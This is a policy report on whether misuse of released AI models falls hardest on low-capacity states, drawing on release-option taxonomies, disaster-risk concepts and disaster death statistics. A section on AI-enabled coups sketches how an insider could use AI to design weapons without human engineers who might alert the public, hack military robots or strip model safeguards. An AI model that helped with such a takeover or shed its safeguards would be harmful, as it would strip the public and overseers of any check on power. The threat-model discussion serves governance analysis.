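# Weak states and the release of advanced AI: who bears the harm, and should release decisions count it?

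## How AI models are released and what makes a state vulnerable

Companies that train advanced AI models decide, largely by their own rules, who may use each model and on what terms, and they usually decide once for the whole world. A model that is good at finding software flaws then becomes available on the same day to people who might attack a tax office that has a round-the-clock security team and to people who might attack one that has two technicians and a ten-year-old server. Attacks using the same model may do more damage to the second office. Does the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons fall hardest on low-capacity states, meaning states with little ability to raise revenue, deliver public services and enforce rules? And should developers give those states more weight in release decisions?

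There is little direct evidence from weak states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, lists regional variation in AI risk as an open research gap, especially for Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also estimates that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of those regions, compared with more than half the population in some countries. Low use protects these states only partly, because people who misuse a model often harm people in other countries.

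### The release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from a model that never leaves the company to one that is fully open. According to Solaiman, each level involves a tradeoff between concentrating power and containing risk. Five options are enough for the question in this report.

| Option | Who gets the model | What the developer can still control |
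|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Company staff | Everything, unless someone steals the model |
| Restricted access | Users the developer has vetted, often for defensive work | Each user, and so each country; it can watch use and withdraw access |
| Staged release | Successively wider groups | The pace, and each group's access while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| General access through the company's servers | Anyone who opens an account | Which countries it serves, which accounts it closes, which requests it blocks |
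| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's trained parameters | Almost nothing beyond licence terms that it cannot monitor |

Unless the developer releases the weights openly, the model normally stays on computers that the developer runs, and users send it requests over the internet. Governance researchers call this structured access. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can enforce use policies, monitor what people do and revoke their access. Under restricted access, the developer also chooses at the start who can use the model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking ability through Project Glasswing.

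Releasing a model in stages gives people time to respond to problems before it is widely available. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few chosen deployers, so that if a problem appears, the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. The last stage may be publishing the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The time between stages helps a country only if somebody there knows about the model and has the means to prepare.

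Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, gives weak protection because training on a few harmful examples can undo it. Tse and colleagues point out that unskilled users don't need to do this themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to run. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can do this at the frontier.

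Open-weight models are also especially useful in places with few resources, because local developers can adapt them to minority languages and run them where internet connections are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that without such models, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so any protection from a closed release may not last long.

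Restricting access by country offers limited protection. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, but a user elsewhere can route a connection through a permitted one. A more basic problem is that these lists don't limit which countries users can target. If a company closed its service to Mali, Malian civil servants could no longer use the model to check their own systems, while a criminal in Europe could still use it to attack them. Vetting users and closing abusive accounts worldwide would probably help a low-capacity state more than blocking access from its territory.

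### Marginal risk

Developers usually assess a model's *marginal risk* rather than its danger in the abstract. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new model explains a known hacking technique no better than a free model that criminals already have, its marginal risk in that respect is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

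The idea is sound but hard to apply. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. Small increases in risk also add up. If, for illustration, each of ten successive releases raised expected damage by 3 per cent, the total would rise by about 34 per cent, although no single release looked serious.

Most leading developers now publish a *frontier safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these documents focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The triggers are mainly capabilities of the model, which a company can test in its own laboratory before release.

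Tse and colleagues also consider the society that receives the model. In their scheme, a release poses an unacceptable risk when the combination of what the model can do, who might misuse it, and the setting in which it runs exceeds what a society can absorb. The same model can therefore be acceptable for one society but not for another. This works for a service confined to one country, but an open-weight model reaches every country, so somebody must decide whose resilience sets the threshold: that of the average country, the developer's own country, or the least protected country.

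### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the two capacities

Disaster researchers use a set of terms to explain why one event does more damage in one place than in another, and most of these terms also apply to AI. Two events unrelated to AI illustrate them. In September 2023, Storm Daniel flooded central Greece and, a few days later, the Libyan city of Derna. In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry (ransomware is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) spread through hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS).

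The *hazard* is the damaging event or attempt, here the rain and the malicious program. *Hazard*, in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines the term to include human activities as well as natural processes, so a criminal ransomware campaign counts. The definition excludes armed conflict. In this analysis, war is a background condition that makes other hazards worse.

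*Exposure* means the people, systems and assets that the hazard can reach. Exposure to a flood depends on location, and UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) refers to people and assets "located in hazard-prone areas". In Derna, dense settlements lined the river below two dams. *Interplay of climate change-exacerbated rainfall, exposure and vulnerability led to widespread impacts* (Zachariah, Kotroni and colleagues) cites a preliminary estimate of 2,217 buildings in the path of the water. Exposure to malware depends on connection to other systems, so a hospital that keeps all its records on paper has almost none. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) counts 34 infected hospital trusts and another 46 that were disrupted because they shared systems with infected organisations or took preventive action.

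*Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make harm more likely once the hazard arrives. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) lists physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. Engineers relied on short rainfall records when they built Derna's dams in the 1970s, and years of conflict had left the dams without proper maintenance. In the English case, the condition was out-of-date software. None of the affected organisations had installed a Microsoft update that the NHS's own technology body had told them to apply.

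*Coping capacity* covers the means to absorb, respond to and recover from a shock immediately after it hits. UNDRR's *Capacity* adds that it requires continuing good management in normal times. Greece's national observatory placed the coming rain in its most severe category two days ahead. Libya had a three-day forecast of the storm's track, but Zachariah and colleagues could not establish how far warnings reached the public or the emergency services. The NHS declared a major incident three hours after the first alert, staff went back to paper notes, and five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals. It was also lucky, because a researcher found a way to halt the program that evening. Diversion also requires other facilities that can take the work. Ransomware severely disrupted the processing of patient samples at South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service (Pillay 2024, *Cyberattack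 on the NHLS Network*).

*Adaptive capacity* works more slowly. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines it in terms of the ability to adjust to potential damage. In practice it consists of policies and investments that lower future harm over years, such as rebuilding dams for heavier rain or funding NHS organisations to upgrade their software after WannaCry. It overlaps with vulnerability, because a programme of software updates is adaptive capacity, and computers later become vulnerable without one.

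The storm killed at least 17 people in Greece. In Derna, the early count was 3,958 confirmed deaths with more than 10,000 people missing, and *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* (2025) gives more than 5,000 casualties. These figures don't isolate the effect of weak government, because the hazard also differed. Zachariah and colleagues estimate that rain as extreme as Libya's comes once in 300 to 600 years, compared with once in 80 to 250 years for central Greece.

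A common shorthand for risk, used in PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The formula is not exact, but because its terms are multiplied, a very low value for one can keep the risk small even when another is high. A state with very poor defences but very few networked systems may therefore face a small cyber risk, which will grow as the state digitises.

### State capacity

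In this account, weak states differ from others in their *state capacity*, which Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, defines as a government's ability to raise taxes and provide public goods. Tol considers it a neglected part of adaptive capacity. Most studies measure adaptive capacity by income per person, and Tol objects that this leaves only one piece of advice for governments, which is to raise incomes before the next disaster. Protection also takes political will and an administration that can deliver complicated projects. The Dutch, for example, began their great dike-building programme soon after a new constitution created a strong central government accountable to a broad share of the population.

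*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes country-level indicators of resilience to AI risks. It also separates state capacity from economic development and from democracy and peace. It suggests measuring state capacity by tax revenue as a share of GDP, government control of territory and the impartiality of public services. It classes these measures under vulnerability, whereas Tol classes state capacity under adaptive capacity. The difference matters little, because a government that cannot collect taxes will struggle to pay both for ambulances this year and for safer dams in ten years.

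Poverty and low state capacity often go together, but not always. Libya has large oil revenues and is not among the world's poorest countries, yet it could not keep two dams in repair. PreventionWeb cautions against treating capacity as simply the opposite of vulnerability, since poor communities have knowledge, skills and social ties that help them cope. Conflict is also distinct from low state capacity. It wrecked public administration in Libya, but Ukraine has kept collecting taxes and running digital public services through a full-scale invasion.

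The label "Global South" is the least useful one here because it covers states with very different capacities. India has many millions of poor people, but its government runs an identity system covering more than a billion residents and a national computer emergency response team. The government of the Democratic Republic of Congo collects little tax and has lacked control of parts of its territory for decades; in January 2025 the armed group M23 took Goma, the largest city in the east. India's technology minister, in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, writes of "India and the Global South" as having common needs in AI safety. That may be right about access to computing power, but a release policy that treated India and Congo alike would misjudge at least one of them. National averages also hide differences within countries, and a rural clinic in a poor Indian state may be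 no better defended than one in Congo.

### Absolute and relative harm

"Hardest hit" can refer to absolute or relative harm. *Absolute harm* is the total loss in deaths, money or disabled systems. *Relative harm* is the loss per exposed person or system, or as a share of GDP. Suppose the same malware reaches two countries. One has 10,000 exposed hospital computers and loses 200 of them (2 per cent). The other has 300 and loses 90 (30 per cent). The larger country suffers more than twice as much absolute harm, but the smaller country's relative harm is fifteen times as high.

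Real cases follow the same pattern. Ghafur and colleagues estimated that the infected English hospitals lost £5.9 million worth of activity, and found no increase in deaths. They also cite a broader government estimate of about £92 million, most of it for repairing systems and recovering data. That £92 million is less than 0.005 per cent of Britain's economy of roughly £2 trillion a year. The same amount would be more than 4 per cent of a £2 billion economy, although a country of that size would have far fewer hospital computers to infect.

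Losses measured as a share of GDP leave out deaths, which can be measured as a share of population instead. Derna had about 100,000 inhabitants, according to the displacement report *Libya*, and the early confirmed death toll alone was about 4 per cent of them. A developer that adds up expected losses worldwide in money will give most weight to large digital economies, because they have the most valuable systems. A disaster on Derna's scale in a small, poor state would barely change the total.

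## The argument that release decisions should count the least protected countries

In climate policy, mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide, and adaptation means preparing for the warming that comes anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI. Developers and regulators can change which models exist and who gets them. Others, from hospital managers to electoral commissions, can adapt by reducing the harm a model does once it is available. A developer that looks only at its model leaves out how much each country can adapt.

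They expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. When so many developers can build a capable model, some will release one without safeguards, however careful the others are. Adaptation also lets people keep useful capabilities. Removing a model's knowledge of virology would stop it from helping a medical student or a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist trying to make a virus.

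### From release to damage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person to trick them into giving access to a computer system. A company develops a general-purpose model, which spreads until the criminal can get it. The criminal uses it to write convincing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when someone falls for a message and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and more people die as a result.

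After the model has spread, people can still intervene at three points. *Avoidance* measures make the harmful use harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff names and contact details private or by making punishment likely. *Defence* measures make the messages less likely to work if the criminal sends them anyway. The manufacturer can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after the criminal has got in. The company may have put false documents among the real ones, and the government can give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who often needs their know-how to use the files.

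An arms manufacturer can pay for much of this itself. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid or a hospital network, and the measures in that case depend more on the state.

| Type of measure | Examples from Bernardi and colleagues | What the country needs to have already |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to prosecute attackers; early detection of intruders | Investigators with whom foreign police will work; staff who monitor networks day and night |
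| Defence | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks | A record of which systems it runs; technicians with the time and authority to repair them |
| Remedy | Compensation; backup power for hospitals; rehearsed plans for restarting the grid | Public money or an insurance market; fuel, spare parts and engineers |

The right-hand column is an inference from what each measure involves, because Bernardi and colleagues do not compare countries. But they say that adaptation depends on organisations' technical, financial and institutional capacities, and that AI may create problems faster than societies can deal with them. They also warn that slow adaptation can have lasting effects, because some damage is hard to reverse.

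Compensating people harmed by an AI system built in another country can be difficult, especially in weak states. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that courts must decide which country's law applies, standards of compensation differ, and some judicial systems have far less capacity than others. Private insurance could pay victims without settling who was at fault, but Tran warns that relying on it would deepen inequality where insurance markets are weak. International funds like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries could fill the gap, although Tran doubts that rival AI powers will agree on one soon. The analysis is legal and does not count claims, so it explains why a clinic in a weak state might go uncompensated but not how often this happens.

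Some remedies depend more on particular institutions than on wealth or general state capacity. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a government can rerun an election corrupted by manipulation, and one of their examples is Malawi, among the poorest countries in the world. Its judges annulled the 2019 presidential election over irregularities that did not involve AI, and voters chose a different president in 2020. This was possible because Malawi had an independent court, which many richer countries lack.

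Adaptation also takes information and time. According to Bernardi and colleagues, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and repeat the process as the technology changes. In the United States, two government research agencies funded work to secure infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. Few low-capacity states have an agency that could do the same. Even Britain's AI Safety Institute, which exists to test advanced models, had trouble getting access to some of them before their release in early 2024. A government without such an institute will usually learn about a new capability when the public does, or when someone uses it against one of the government's ministries.

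### Resilience in AI-producing countries

Many people in AI governance accept that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and conclude that societies should become more resilient. A developer could then reason that releasing a riskier model becomes acceptable as banks, hospitals and power companies improve their defences. The argument for counting the least protected countries is a reply to this reasoning.

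According to this argument, most of the money and expertise for AI resilience is in the countries that build advanced AI or in other rich ones. Improving resilience also depends on things those countries already have, such as security specialists in essential services, working clinics and sanitation, supply chains that hold up during a quarantine, and officials who can call someone at an AI company in an emergency. Money for AI resilience cannot quickly create these where they are missing. Public trust and competent administration take especially long to build, and many low-capacity states are unlikely to have them by 2030. An openly released model still reaches those states, or people who can attack them. Good defences in California or London therefore do not show that the release is safe for Bamako or Port-au-Prince.

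This conclusion implies only that resilience in a developer's own country is not sufficient grounds for release. It doesn't imply that developers should withhold every model that could do harm in a weak state, because the benefits there may be larger than the harm.

Three conditions common in weak states could increase the harm from advanced AI. Armed groups may adapt models for use in a civil war. Officials may not know enough about AI to see an attack coming, and may struggle to coordinate even when they do. Repairs may also take longer, since a region with few electrical engineers will be slower to restore power after an attack on the grid. The claim about repairs seems the strongest of the three, because it holds whatever caused the failure. But a shortage of technical skill could also reduce harm, because fewer local people would be able to misuse a model, and poorly connected countries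 have fewer systems to attack.

People who make this argument offer two conjectural scenarios. In one, a region tries to build its own digital banking system. Rival groups in the region get hold of AI hacking tools, and thefts become so frequent that the region abandons the project and keeps using cash. Years later, a foreign company sells it a finished system with AI protection built in. The region now has digital banking but never learned to build or run it, and the supplier can raise prices or make demands. The loss is a delay in development, which no list of cyber incidents would record.

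In the other scenario, a new government rules a country with a history of civil war, and insurgents use a foreign model to produce false stories about it in the country's many languages. Many citizens have only recently gone online, and the government has no contacts at the large technology companies who could help it slow the spread. It responds with force and becomes as brutal as the regime it replaced. Each step is possible, but the scenario requires all of them. The models have to write well in small languages, the stories have to change what people believe, and the government has to choose repression over the alternatives. Governments have also used "disinformation" as a pretext for repression when no AI was involved, so it would be hard to tell afterwards how much the model had contributed.

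### Building, copying or buying defences

The argument would lose much of its force if weak states could get good defences quickly. Some defences are simple enough to build almost anywhere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airports around the world, including those in very poor countries, adopted similar security checks. But airports are a favourable case, because each is a single guarded site and foreign authorities can refuse its flights if it fails an inspection. The nearest equivalents in computer security are probably offline backups and a second step at login. A small ministry can manage both, and they would prevent a good deal of damage. No comparably simple step would protect a country against a new pathogen.

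Other defences are hard to invent but easy to copy. If researchers in one country found a reliable way to watermark AI output (that is, to hide a signal in it that identifies it as machine-made), everyone could use the method. Repairs to widely used software already spread this way, although somebody still has to install them, which the English hospitals infected by WannaCry had not done. Automatic updates mostly remove this difficulty. Some forms of resilience therefore do spread between countries. A repair to a phone's operating system can protect users in Chad as well as in Canada, although Canada's emergency doctors and criminal investigators are of little use to a hospital in Chad.

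A government can also buy protection, for instance by paying a foreign company to monitor its networks. This would probably reduce the number of successful attacks, and for a state with two security technicians it may be the only realistic option. The main objection is dependence. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers take most of the gains, and concludes that countries with no frontier AI of their own would then have very little economic or political leverage over the AI powers. A government in that position could not bargain much over the price of its defences or over whose intelligence service sees its data. It might also have to side with either the United States or China to get those defences. These are serious losses of sovereignty, but a country can become more dependent and still be better protected.

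A further practical objection is that restraint by one developer helps a weak state only if attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones, so holding a model back may gain only some months for everybody else. Weak states benefit if somebody uses those months to repair their systems or train their staff, but otherwise they face the same attacks a little later.

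### AI-enabled coups

A related argument holds that AI-enabled coups will come first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. An American developer answers to American law and public opinion. It could obey every rule at home and still supply a faction planning a coup abroad, in return for minerals, market access or political alignment. In its dispute with the US defence department over mass surveillance, for example, Anthropic insisted on protection for Americans but not for people elsewhere. Once the methods had worked in a country with few safeguards, others could use them in countries with more.

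Foreign companies have helped the powerful in weaker states before. The United Fruit Company was Guatemala's largest landowner, and its opposition to land reform contributed to the US-backed coup of 1954. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents, which Huawei denied. These precedents make it plausible that an AI company could do something similar, but they are weaker evidence that weak states would be affected first. Soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 by ordinary means, which suggests that conditions in such countries favour coups but also that plotters there may gain little from AI.

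On a competing account, the danger lies inside the countries that produce AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the head of an AI company, or a government official, could demand exclusive access to the most advanced systems on grounds of security or productivity. That person could have AI systems design autonomous weapons, without human engineers who might alert the public, or could hack into military robots already in service. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. Forethought considers such a coup possible even in established democracies. Both routes work best where there are advanced AI projects or highly automated armies, and few low-capacity states have either.

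The two accounts have different implications for release decisions. Narrower access may help if the danger is a foreign faction with a capable model, but it is part of the problem if the danger is one person with exclusive access. Solaiman set this concentration of power against the containment of risk. A developer could address part of the danger without restricting access by training its models to refuse to help with a coup in any country. That would work only while the safeguards held, and an insider with full control of the model could remove them.

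### Measuring a country's resilience

A developer that wanted to take weak states into account would need to know which countries are weak in the relevant ways. Gandhi and colleagues designed their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework for this purpose. Tests of a model can only partly predict what will happen in a particular society, so the framework adds indicators of the country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. They developed sample indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks.

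For cyberattacks, the vulnerability indicators include the share of people who use the internet or bank online, and the share of businesses that have suffered an incident. Coping capacity includes the number of security professionals, the national system for responding to incidents, and how widely organisations install updates. Adaptive capacity includes the training of future specialists and security standards for critical infrastructure. For biological attacks, the vulnerability indicators include hospital beds per person, infant mortality and the presence of extremist groups. Coping capacity includes emergency plans and stocks of medicines, and adaptive capacity includes rules that make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

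Some of these indicators are ambiguous for a low-capacity state. A country where few people are online scores well for its low reliance on digital services, which disaster researchers would call low exposure, but it may score badly on almost everything else. Gandhi and colleagues have not settled how to weigh the indicators against each other, and they present their selection as provisional.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data, but the results were hard to interpret. Among Australian businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5 per cent had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an average of 19.5 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This could mean that Australian firms have poor defences, that attackers prefer them, or that they are better at noticing attacks. The researchers had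 no *baseline*, either a standard of adequate resilience or scores for other countries worked out in the same way. They could list areas for improvement, such as medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

They also found no cybersecurity index with useful sub-indicators, whereas the Global Health Security Index gave them detailed scores for biological risk. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. A developer that relied on the rating would have missed this. The gap between rules and practice may well be larger in states that struggle to enforce their rules, and those states are less likely to have an audit that reveals it.

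Australia has a national income of more than $69,000 per person and a government that publishes a lot of data, so the trial provides no direct evidence of how a low-capacity state would score. It does suggest that assessing one would be difficult. Gandhi and colleagues mention questionnaires for local officials as a possible source of data, but officials might give flattering answers if a low score led a developer to restrict what people in their country could do with a model.

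Gandhi and colleagues propose that developers use the results before release. If a country is resilient to cyberattacks, a model with some offensive skill may need less attention there. If the country's resilience is low, the developer might run more evaluations or change the model's *refusal thresholds*, which determine how dangerous a request must look before the model declines it. The idea is easiest to apply when the attacker and the victim live in the same country. Against attackers abroad, it has the same weakness as restricting access by country, and the developer may be unable to tell where the target is. To protect the weakest states from foreign attackers, the developer would have to apply the stricter threshold everywhere, and security researchers worldwide would then get more refusals.

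### Expected harm

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the argument needs to be true:

expected harm = Σ (attempts × chance of success × loss per success)

The symbol Σ means adding up the product for every country. *Attempts* is the expected number of attacks on a country in a given period, *chance of success* is the share of those attacks that succeed, and *loss per success* is the average damage from a successful attack. Of the three kinds of adaptation, avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the loss per success.

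The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. This difference is not necessarily largest in states with weak defences. If 80 per cent of attacks on a poorly defended ministry already succeed, a better hacking tool can raise that share by at most a quarter, to 100 per cent. If only 5 per cent of attacks on a well-defended bank succeed, the same tool could double or triple that share. The chance of a successful attack may therefore rise proportionally more in rich countries.

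The stronger reasons to worry about weak states are the number of attempted attacks and the damage each successful one does. Criminals may now ignore a small ministry because breaking in would take more time than the data is worth. If AI makes an attempt nearly effortless, the ministry becomes worth attacking, and attempts could rise steeply from a low level. Each additional successful attack also does more damage if the ministry has no backups and nobody to call for help. This is a prediction from how attackers choose targets, and it needs checking against data.

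The formula leaves some things out. Its terms influence one another, since attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed. An average loss can hide a small chance of catastrophe. An outbreak that one country fails to contain can spread to its neighbours, so the loss from a successful attack in a weak state can include deaths elsewhere. A plain sum also counts each death or dollar equally wherever it falls, while some decision rules would give extra weight to losses in the least protected countries.

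Nobody can yet fill in the formula for a low-capacity state, but several kinds of evidence bear on parts of it.

| Evidence | Term it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and damage in natural disasters | Loss per success | A storm does not choose its target |
| Counts of cyber incidents | Attempts and chance of success, combined | Weak states may record fewer of the attacks they suffer |
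| Case reports of attacks on governments | Mainly loss per success | Severe cases attract the most reports |
| Experiments and election studies on AI-made disinformation | Chance of success, and sometimes loss | A changed opinion may not change a vote |
| Trials of AI uplift in biology | Attempts and chance of success | Volunteers in a trial are not terrorists |
| Health preparedness scores | Loss per success | A country may have a plan that it cannot carry out |
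| Records of who received restricted AI tools and warnings | Chance of success | Having access to a tool is different from using it well |

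## Disaster statistics: does weak government raise the toll?

There is far more data on how harm varies between countries for natural disasters than for AI misuse, because researchers have recorded floods, storms and earthquakes in rich and poor countries for decades. These records mainly help estimate one part of the expected-harm formula, the loss when a damaging event gets through. They also allow a comparison that is hard to make with crime, because how well a country is run doesn't affect where earthquakes strike. If two countries suffer equally strong shocks and one loses far more people, it is probably because more people were in the way or they were less well protected.

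UNDRR's *Poverty & Death* counts 1.35 million deaths from natural hazards between 1996 and 2015, more than half of them in earthquakes. The overwhelming majority of the deaths occurred in low- and middle-income countries, and the poorest nations lost the most people per disaster and per 100,000 inhabitants. But poor countries differ from rich ones in housing, farming, health and geography as well as in government, and these causes have proved difficult to separate.

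### Income and institutions

Much of this research follows the economist Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). Kahn tested whether income, geography and institutions could predict each country's annual disaster deaths, using EM-DAT, a database kept at the Université Catholique de Louvain. The measures of institutions included democracy, the quality of regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a nation of 100 million people would have about 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000.

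The study has several versions. An early working paper covers 48 nations from 1980 to 1999, and the published article covers 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of natural disaster deaths with respect to income* (2010) quotes the abstract of a third version, which covers 57 nations over the longer period and reaches the same conclusions.

The finding that rich countries have as many disasters as poor ones needs some care, because EM-DAT includes an event only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. A storm that does no damage because the buildings are strong is not recorded. If a rich country and a poor one each appear ten times, the rich one may also have had many other storms that did no harm.

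### Tax revenue and state capacity

Tol tested state capacity more directly, using tax revenue as a share of GDP. Tol also looked at how much of the revenue came from income tax, which is harder to collect than, say, stamp duty.

To fill the gap in EM-DAT, Tol combined it with GAME, a database that lists extreme events by physical measurements such as wind speed, rainfall and earthquake magnitude, including events that hurt nobody. This let Tol estimate separately how likely an event of a given strength was to kill anyone, and how many people it killed if it killed any.

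Tol's coefficients imply that each additional percentage point of GDP that a government collects in tax is associated with about 15 per cent lower odds that a flood kills anyone, and about 11 per cent lower odds that a storm does. Among the events that did kill people, however, each additional point is associated with a higher death toll relative to population, by about 8 per cent for floods and 14 per cent for storms.

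Tol's explanation is that better protection stops the smaller disasters, so the ones that remain are worse on average. Suppose a country has ten floods, nine that kill two people each and one that kills 100, for an average of about 12 deaths per flood. If the government builds dikes that hold back the nine smaller floods, total deaths fall from 118 to 100, but the average per deadly flood rises to 100. When Tol combined both stages in one model, countries with more tax revenue came out safer overall. Tol concludes that preventing harm matters more than reducing it once it occurs.

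This result warrants caution. A larger share of income tax goes with a higher chance that a storm or flood kills someone, but with fewer deaths when one does. Total revenue shows the opposite pattern, though the two measures should agree if they capture the same capacity. The EM-DAT data alone also show little effect of taxation and no significant effect of corruption.

A more serious problem is that the effects of tax revenue mostly disappeared when Tol compared each country only with itself in other years. This method, which economists call country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a long coastline or a location in an earthquake zone. Tol's explanation is that a country's tax revenue changes too little over time to reveal much. That is plausible, but it leaves the evidence that state capacity matters dependent on comparisons between countries,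 which may also differ in ways Tol did not measure.

### Deaths by region

National figures can also mislead because a disaster usually strikes one part of a country. Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, matched 7,061 climate-related disasters in 154 countries between 1990 and 2020 to the regions they hit. They grouped the regions by Human Development Index, a score from 0 to 1 that combines health, education and income. Regions below 0.55 count as low and those at 0.8 or more as very high. In about 14 per cent of the disasters, the region was in a different group from its country as a whole.

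Among people exposed to a storm, the risk of death was 8.2 times as high in low-development regions as in very highly developed ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.16 to 23.06, so it is much clearer that the risk was higher than by how much. For floods the risk was about three times as high. Teber and colleagues counted everyone in the affected administrative region as exposed, which is a rough measure because a flood rarely covers a whole province.

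The rain was more exceptional in Libya than in Greece, which complicates the comparison between Greece and Derna. Teber and colleagues address this problem by using weather records to measure how extreme conditions were in each disaster they studied. Disasters in highly developed regions tended to involve more extreme weather, which suggests that weaker hazards are enough to cause a disaster in less developed ones. Among floods and storms of similar intensity, death rates were still higher in less developed regions, so stronger storms do not explain the gap.

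By 2020, median death rates in regions of medium and high development had fallen to about the level of the most developed regions. In regions of low development, the median rate was three to five times that of the other groups. Many regions of India and China had moved out of the low group since 1990, but most disasters reported in Africa still struck regions in it. On this evidence, a release policy concerned with loss of life would need to look at the least developed places, a much smaller category than "developing countries".

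Inequality within countries matters too, though the pattern is less consistent. In the medium group, regions that lagged behind their national average faced risks close to those of the low group. In the low group, however, storms were deadliest in regions near their national average, where the risk was 13 times that in very highly developed regions. In regions that lagged behind, it was five times as high. Teber and colleagues suggest that local geography may explain this.

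The Human Development Index does not measure the quality of government, as Teber and colleagues acknowledge. Low scores came mainly from education and income. The study is good evidence that some populations have much weaker protection than others, but it cannot show how much of the difference government causes. For example, these data could not distinguish a town that a ministry failed to warn from one too poor to build in concrete.

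The pattern reverses for heat waves, where the estimated risk of death was about nine times higher in the most developed regions than in the least developed. Rich regions have more older people, who are more likely to die in extreme heat. Poor reporting may be just as important. Very highly developed regions accounted for 58 per cent of the heat waves in the data, and officials elsewhere may not record heat deaths at all.

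### Falling death rates and missing losses

People in poor countries have become much safer from climate-related hazards in recent decades. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, analysed 16,412 events between 1980 and 2016 from the insurer Munich Re's database. Between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, deaths per exposed person fell more than sixfold and economic losses per dollar of exposed GDP fell almost fivefold. Poorer countries improved faster than richer ones, but their death rate was still 4.4 times as high at the end of the period. According to Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters*, hazards did not become milder or rarer over the longer run, so the improvement must come largely from better protection.

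In Bangladesh, the best-known case, a cyclone killed more than 300,000 people in 1970. The country has since become a model of disaster preparation, as the epidemiologist Debarati Guha-Sapir says in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. official highlights how better preparation has shrunk disaster deaths* (2024). Its government still collects less than a tenth of GDP in tax. With shelters, volunteers and foreign help, a state can evidently get very good at one kind of protection while remaining weak by Tol's measure. Guha-Sapir adds that in some of the poorest countries, especially in Africa, disaster deaths have stayed the same or risen.

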